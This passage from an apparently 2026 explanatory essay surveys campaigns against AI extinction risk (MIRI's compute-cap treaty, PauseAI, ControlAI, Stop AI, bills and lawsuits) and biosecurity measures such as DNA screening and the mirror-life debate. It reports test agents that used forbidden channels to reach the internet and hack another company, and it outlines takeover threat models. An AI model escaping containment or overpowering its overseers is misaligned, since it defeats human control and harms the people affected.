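In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on a lawsuit, Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that this kind of evidence proves less. People fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict completely, because engineers and regulators can test, monitor and limit the risks. This is a fair reply about today's models but a less convincing one about a superintelligence, because aircraft became safe partly through the study of crashes, and Scher and colleagues expect the first serious failure of a superintelligence to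 be one humanity could not recover from.

Some AI companies propose having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if the companies were far more cautious, but they worry that a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to help, and that a stronger one may already have the wrong goals.

The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would gain the power to override people. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could end in extinction. The system might kill people to stop them building rivals to it, or destroy them as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't involve human survival. They also argue that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, take few resources to mount and are too hard to defend against, and that a hostile superintelligence would need only one. This is their reply to the many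 people who expect society to adapt and build defences, as it has with other dangerous technologies.

This step is the most speculative, since nobody has observed a system with nearly that much power. An incident in July 2026 is slightly relevant. By Hetzscholdt's account, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when the agents found forbidden ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents broke through limits to pursue a task, which largely fits the argument. But the task was itself hacking, and getting out of a test environment is far easier than overpowering governments.

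Hardly anyone denies that AI companies are racing. Each expects the others to carry on if it stops, and Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would come even without him. People disagree about how to respond. Opponents of a halt often say that if America slows down, China will not. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world.

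The argument concludes that development must stop until someone can show it is safe. MIRI defends this conclusion with a strong claim and a weaker one. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the strong claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause extinction. The draft treaty rests on the weaker claim that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure many researchers give, is unacceptable. That chance would mean some 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, so this argument does not depend on counting future generations, as Bostrom's does.

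The weaker claim is easier to defend. Researchers who put the chance at 10 per cent evidently expect at least one of the earlier steps to fail, yet they can still support a halt. But the figure justifies a halt only if the halt would remove much of the danger and its drawbacks would be bearable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would acquire surveillance powers that they could abuse. A secret project might also continue despite the halt.

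### How chips would make a treaty enforceable

Inspectors may be able to count chips, though they cannot check the code written in every country. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers, and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide limit on the computation anyone could use.

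MIRI's version would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover runs as large as those that trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), neither of which was the most advanced model of 2025. People could still use models that already existed.

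Governments would first have to find the chips already in use, using supply records, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

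A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. An H100 running at half its top speed can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. Sixteen of them in a basement would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would pass 10²² in about a week, so small violations would be easy, but these matter much less.

That calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could do in about nine days what would now take them two years. Progress can also come suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

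For this reason the treaty would also ban research into better algorithms for general AI, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They hope to verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But research is much harder to detect than a data centre, so this ban would be far harder to enforce than the limits on chips. If the ban failed, those limits would gradually stop working too.

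The United States and China would form the first Executive Council and bring in other countries. If a country refused, members would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, wording broad enough to include sabotage or force. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, strong controls on misuse are in place, and there is a single project under worldwide monitoring.

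They concede that no such agreement is politically possible yet and propose starting with transparency between governments. But if governments wait until a company has trained a system that can largely automate AI research, they would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would be much more intrusive. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that people inside the leading companies expected AI to be able to improve itself soon.

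### PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI

While MIRI writes books and policy papers, PauseAI tries to build a mass movement. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 as a network of local groups, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025). PauseAI asks for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems and organises small, legal protests, often outside companies' offices.

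A supporter commenting on the guide quoted PauseAI's description of most of its members as techno-optimists who had been excited about AI and found the danger hard to accept. That makes many of them similar in temperament to the extropians of the 1990s. The movement's protests remain small. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign, under a headline about why so few people join the protests.

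ControlAI, which grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023, lobbies legislators rather than organising demonstrations, though it once flew a blimp over an international summit on AI safety. It demands that nobody anywhere develop superintelligence. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, the group says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. The British supporters make up less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament, but no other group in this field has won the named support of so many elected politicians.

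According to PauseAI, Stop AI began in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders refused to let the future founders break the law in protests. Stop AI grew out of an online campaign against artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it opposes AGI itself, meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks, which would probably arrive before superintelligence. Transformer describes arrests in February 2025, when three members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and a hunger strike that September. Members have also heckled speakers at effective altruist events.

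In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who was preventing him from buying weapons. The group denounced him and alerted the authorities, and OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices. PauseAI's American branch stressed that it did not work with Stop AI, although PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man the year before. Violence is a fairly obvious danger in a movement whose members believe that a few companies may kill everyone. The argument for a treaty does not support attacking those companies' staff, and an attack would probably set the campaign back by years.

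All three groups keep some distance from the older network. ControlAI criticises Coefficient Giving at length in its published plan. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) One of Stop AI's best-known supporters, Émile Torres, is a prominent critic of effective altruism. PauseAI's leaders in Britain and America came from effective altruism, but the American leader, Holly Elmore, has become steadily more critical of it.

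### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, was the first of the well-known open letters, and it asked for much less than a ban. It called on laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control of civilisation. The leading companies did not pause, but PauseAI took its main demand from the letter.

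Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that governments and others should treat reducing the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explains in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. The sentence does not call for a pause, a law or any other measure.

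This is probably why so many different people could sign it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. Martin Hellman, who had analysed nuclear deterrence at the Mountain View seminar in 2008, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compares the moment to the one before the atomic bomb and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. The sentence put extinction from AI beside dangers that governments already employed people to prevent, which made the concern respectable in a way that the transhumanist email lists never could.

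By October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted by Scher and colleagues, and strong public support. The 2023 letter would have let training resume after a fixed period, but the new statement would make developers wait until scientists and the public were satisfied. The new requirement of public support would keep even a safe superintelligence off limits until the public wanted it. The heads of the big AI companies, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

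*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 drew in organisations with no history in the field. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's main union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it. Its stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI, which teachers worried about their jobs and researchers worried about extinction can both support.

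That August, WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) similarly combined calls for a temporary pause and a global treaty with calls for stronger data protection and legal liability for AI companies. Coalitions of this kind bring in more people, but their members may want different things. For example, a union might accept a superintelligence ban that still let AI replace its members, or it might consider the ban irrelevant.

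In September 2026, people inside the AI industry brought extinction back to the centre of the campaign. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accused it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Bloomberg counted more than 150 million views of his statement.

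Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

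Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) includes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among nine experts sounding the alarm, though his warning did not go as far as some others. He wrote that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but that at the present pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warnings as a "doom loop".

Critics also suspected that the warnings were marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds valuable and strict regulation could protect the leading companies from competition. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That defence is weaker for colleagues who still held shares as Anthropic prepared to go public.

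Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he is one of the people whose job is to produce one. This remark is his most useful, and it does not depend on anyone's motives or on a probability. It supports the first step of MIRI's argument but leaves open whether a plan could come in time.

By then, company heads were themselves asking for a slowdown, whereas in 2023 they had agreed only that the risk deserved priority. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that these calls added to the attention.

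In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had signed the center's one-sentence statement in 2023. The signatories of the new statement objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model.

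The signatories included the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens extinction. Some signatories wanted faster AI development. People with different views on AI can agree that a company does not live up to its claims, so the signatures are not evidence of support for a ban.

### Bills, lawsuits and what governments took up

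Legislators in two countries tried to turn the demand into law that autumn. On the day Coxon resigned, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the British Parliament to ban developing, deploying or operating such systems. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published their letter. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

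US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Sanders thinks the United States and China could reach agreements similar to the nuclear treaties between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. On the same day, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

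The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. The Democrats have since won control, but President Trump, who could veto it, has shown little interest in restricting AI.

Even a legislature willing to ban superintelligence would have trouble defining it. Sanders and Casar define it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. ControlAI defines it as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, and MIRI as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. A system that far outdid mathematicians but failed at ordinary jobs would arguably meet the first half of Sanders and Casar's definition but not MIRI's. The danger is also supposed to come from building such a system at all, so a court that could recognise one only afterwards would be too late. MIRI's limit on computation is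 cruder, but a company can know before it starts whether it would exceed the limit.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's superintelligence unit in a Californian court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and all but the last had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Hetzscholdt, they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and to stop AI from directing research into more capable AI. That would freeze progress well short of superintelligence. The proposal is closer to the 2023 letter than to the 2025 statement, but it has no end date.

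The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
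- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also allege that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance and has forced them to divert money and staff from other work, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Much of their evidence comes from the defendants' own executives. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the central allegation is that the companies knowingly created a catastrophic risk. Public warnings are good evidence of what a company knew, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Quoting them in a complaint may also lead executives to say less in future.

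Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of safety failures substantial but the claims of existential risk speculative. He also doubts that existing law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. The hacking allegations look the most promising, because breaking into computers is already illegal. A ruling on those alone might force companies to contain their agents better without affecting the race to superintelligence.

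Florida has sought a narrower restriction. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards. If that account is right, one state's lawsuit was followed by a more concrete change at a leading company than the 2023 letter achieved, although the timing alone does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

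No national government has adopted a ban, but Burnham took up part of what the 70 parliamentarians asked for. On 30 November he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), uses language similar to the campaigners', but a company that disclosed its risks and passed the checks could still build a superintelligence.

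## Groups working against engineered pandemics

Biosecurity groups want governments, DNA synthesis companies and laboratories to make it harder to start a pandemic, and health services to notice and contain one sooner. They rarely ask anyone to stop developing biotechnology. Most also avoid the word "extinction", although donors who worry about extinction pay for much of their work.

The older groups came out of public health and national security. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began in 1998 as a centre for civilian defence against biological weapons. Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001. Its large biology programme developed the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which became a separate organisation in Geneva in 2024. SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity are newer and closer to effective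 altruism. SecureBio, which the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt helped to found, looks for new pathogens in wastewater and tests AI models on virology. Blueprint works on protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

### Why they seldom speak of extinction

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed a Senate bill on DNA screening, praising it for helping American innovation, national resilience and public safety. British ministers use similar language. The foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report calls biological risks "an existential threat to our way of life", but the minister evidently meant severe disruption.

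Groups working against engineered pandemics can make their case to governments without appealing to the risk of extinction. The officials who would have to act are responsible for health, defence and trade over the next few years, and a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be reason enough for them. Covid-19 gives them a recent example of a pandemic, but they have no example of human extinction. Most of the measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so a government can adopt them without taking any view on the far future.

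Another reason is specific to biology. Proving that a pathogen could kill everyone would require describing it, which responsible researchers will not do. Their restraint is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most extreme claims.

Publicly available evidence suggests that killing everyone with a pandemic would be very hard. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and the 1918 influenza killed at most a few per cent of the world's population. People differ in their resistance, many live in remote places, and those who hear of mass deaths elsewhere take precautions. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Past natural diseases are a weaker guide to engineered pathogens, and forecasts of pandemic extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A pandemic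 that killed a large part of humanity is much more plausible than one that killed everyone.

These organisations worry about accidents, state weapons and misuse by small groups. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to a huge secret weapons programme, which the Soviet Union ran after joining the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The treaty still has no inspectors. A government has little reason to want a weapon that would spread back to its own people, so a state programme would be more likely to cause a global pandemic through a leak or a miscalculation than on purpose.

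A few small groups have wanted mass death for its own sake, but they have lacked the ability to cause it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Biosecurity groups fear that better tools will reduce the skill needed to make such weapons.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it, before filling the order. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital design into physical material.

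In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not vetted the order properly. The leading companies then formed a consortium and agreed to screen orders voluntarily, and the American government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010. A federal framework in 2024 was the first to tie screening to research funding. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

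Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

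Its main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that these laboratories do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. Large DNA companies support such a law, probably because they now compete with firms that avoid the cost of screening.

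Experts who spoke to *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* report. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Esvelt hoped companies would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

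Britain has had voluntary guidance for all users and suppliers since October 2024. In July 2026 the government said it would decide within a year whether to give the guidance legal force. A month later, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, said that ministers were considering amending existing law to require screening, citing people familiar with the discussions.

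The strictest proposal is the European Union's Biotech Act, which the European Commission put forward in December 2025. It would make every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU screen its orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, wants to go further by requiring licences for buyers of the most worrying products, much as governments control the ingredients of illegal drugs.

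Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reports that EU ministers agreed a position in June 2026, but on a companion law covering genetically modified microbes and the processing of organs. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain nor the EU requires every DNA company to screen.

An American law could still have effects abroad. Buyers in the United States purchase 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen. *Closing the implementation gap* describes how IBBIS gives away screening software to try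 to remove cost as an excuse for not screening.

*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis in which each £1 spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits. Any such ratio depends on guesses about how often people would attempt an attack and how many attempts screening would stop, so it is much less reliable than it looks. The better argument is that screening is cheap and many companies already do it.

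### Early detection and cleaner air

Infected people shed genetic material from pathogens into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Most wastewater programmes test for particular diseases, and Britain's has covered 31 sites and 12 priority pathogens. SecureBio and some government laboratories use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting particular pathogens, so it could detect one that nobody expected.

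If infections double every three days, a warning issued ten days earlier comes when there are about a tenth as many cases. Early warning would matter most with an infection that spread unnoticed, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

British hospitals offer some evidence that the method works for patients. Eighteen sites now use metagenomics for severe respiratory illness, and diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. But finding a new germ in a city's sewage is harder than finding one in a very ill patient, because it would be a tiny fraction of the material, and a warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

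The British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a non-profit laboratory that will use AI to work on early detection and faster vaccines. The advertised £300 million includes £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, but mostly in computing, access to their models and technical support, so the laboratory will have much less than £300 million in cash.

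Protective equipment and clean air can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Blueprint Biosecurity promotes reusable respirators, which filter better than surgical masks and can last for months, so that nurses, power-station staff and food distributors could keep working through a severe pandemic. Indoors, ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and some kinds of ultraviolet light inactivate microbes in the air. Laboratory tests support using ultraviolet light, but there is far less evidence on how many infections it would prevent in schools and offices.

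For someone worried about extinction, these are probably the most important measures on the list. Screening makes a pandemic less likely to start, whereas good respirators would keep some people alive even if everything else failed, and would keep running the services that other people depend on. They also provide no knowledge that an attacker could use.

### Limits on risky research

Biologists argue most fiercely about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study them. Defenders say the research helps them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents answer that the benefits have been small and that a single escape could start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent. Whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory is unresolved, so neither side can use it to settle the argument. Trump's order of May 2025 suspended federal funding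 for the most dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

Limits on research burden science more than screening does, because they stop some scientists from doing legitimate work. They also depend on judging in advance which experiments are dangerous. Biologists have come closest to agreeing on limits for work to create an organism that does not yet exist.

### Mirror life

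Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins, but nobody has made a mirror cell or found one in nature.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so many of the defences that people, animals and plants have against ordinary bacteria might fail against mirror ones. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control them. An escaped mirror bacterium could therefore spread through the environment and go on infecting many species. This matters for extinction because, unlike in an ordinary pandemic, people who survived the first infections by isolating themselves would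 still have to live and grow food in that environment.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria. Two of them recalled in Think Global Health that some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology. The group thought someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. According to Chemistry World, they judged the foreseeable benefits "limited", since manufacturers could make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence of safety, but wanted research on how to prepare for them. Axios corrected its article *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) to explain that they had called for a halt, not a ban.

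The warning gained support quickly. In February 2025 nearly 100 people signed a statement at the conference The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The signatories wanted nobody to make such organisms until research had convincingly ruled out severe risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists met again that year at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Chinese scientists have joined the warnings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

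International bodies took up the subject in 2026. In February, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) noted that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and that making mirror genomes or a full set of mirror proteins could be a key step. In March, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, although BBC Science Focus reports that technical obstacles make a mirror cell impossible for now. In its July progress report, the British government listed mirror biology among the longer-term subjects it is following.

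None of this is binding. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told The Biologist he was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how early to stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the chemistry behind such drugs would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

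A few critics think worrying about mirror bacteria is a distraction. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, collected comments from scientists who consider current work on dangerous viruses a far more urgent concern. The forum essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* accepts the warning but points out that it is a prediction about cells nobody has studied, and that they might turn out to be much less dangerous. That uncertainty matters less than it would for most technologies, because society would lose so little by giving up mirror bacteria.

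The 2025 conference took its name and site from a February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues had asked scientists to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, attended the 1975 conference and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to its risk. American officials turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents failed to happen.

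In both cases, researchers warned about their own field before any disaster. But scientists in 1975 already had the technique and expected great benefits from it, so they asked how to continue safely. Those who warned about mirror life did so at least a decade before they expected anyone to be able to create it, and they saw little reason to continue. This makes mirror life an encouraging example but a poor model for AI, where companies already have valuable products and are racing to improve them. Asilomar's critics also complain that scientists settled the rules largely among themselves and left biological weapons off the agenda. Scientists have at least discussed mirror life with governments and international bodies from early on.

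### Whether AI helps novices

Much of the recent urgency about screening comes from the fear that chatbots will give untrained people expert help. AI models now score better than many specialists on written tests of virology. According to the Star, the *New York Times* reported in April 2026 that chatbots had explained to scientists how to make biological weapons. However, someone with no laboratory experience would still have to carry out such instructions successfully.

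Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

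The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), though chance could explain the gap. Its members also got further through the procedures on average, and led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

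Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty is seeing how to do things. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices could not always tell that the answers were wrong.

The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting whether AI doubled the odds of finishing. The researchers also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project.

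The trial provides a baseline for newer models and a good reason not to infer practical danger from test scores alone, but it cannot set an upper limit on that danger. Hong and colleagues say their results may not suit a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. They also did not test trained biologists, who can spot bad answers and may gain more from good ones. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute found models were better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish. Only another laboratory trial, with current models and more participants, could show how far the practical gap has closed.

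### Warnings that spread dangerous ideas

Before publishing, Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to consider whether their paper might do harm. Bostrom calls this problem an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Critics object that biosecurity campaigns may give people ideas they would otherwise never have had. A well-known example is a 1999 memo in which al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

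Biosecurity groups reply that governments will not pay for defences, or restrict a profitable industry, unless they are told why. The groups try to describe the general danger and the remedy publicly while withholding details that would help an attacker. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), a funder's plan for DNA security, sets a goal of having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and customers by 2030. It also calls for "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor cannot easily learn which suppliers might let an order through.

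The reply works well for mirror life, because no terrorist could have built a mirror bacterium in 2024, while some of the researchers who might eventually have done so changed their plans. It works less well where the means already exist, since someone can then learn where to look from even a vague warning. But keeping evidence secret prevents officials and outside scientists from correcting mistakes in it. Supporters of respirators, ventilation and wastewater monitoring largely avoid this dilemma, since they can cite Covid-19 without describing any new weapon.

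## The view that catastrophe comes from fragile societies

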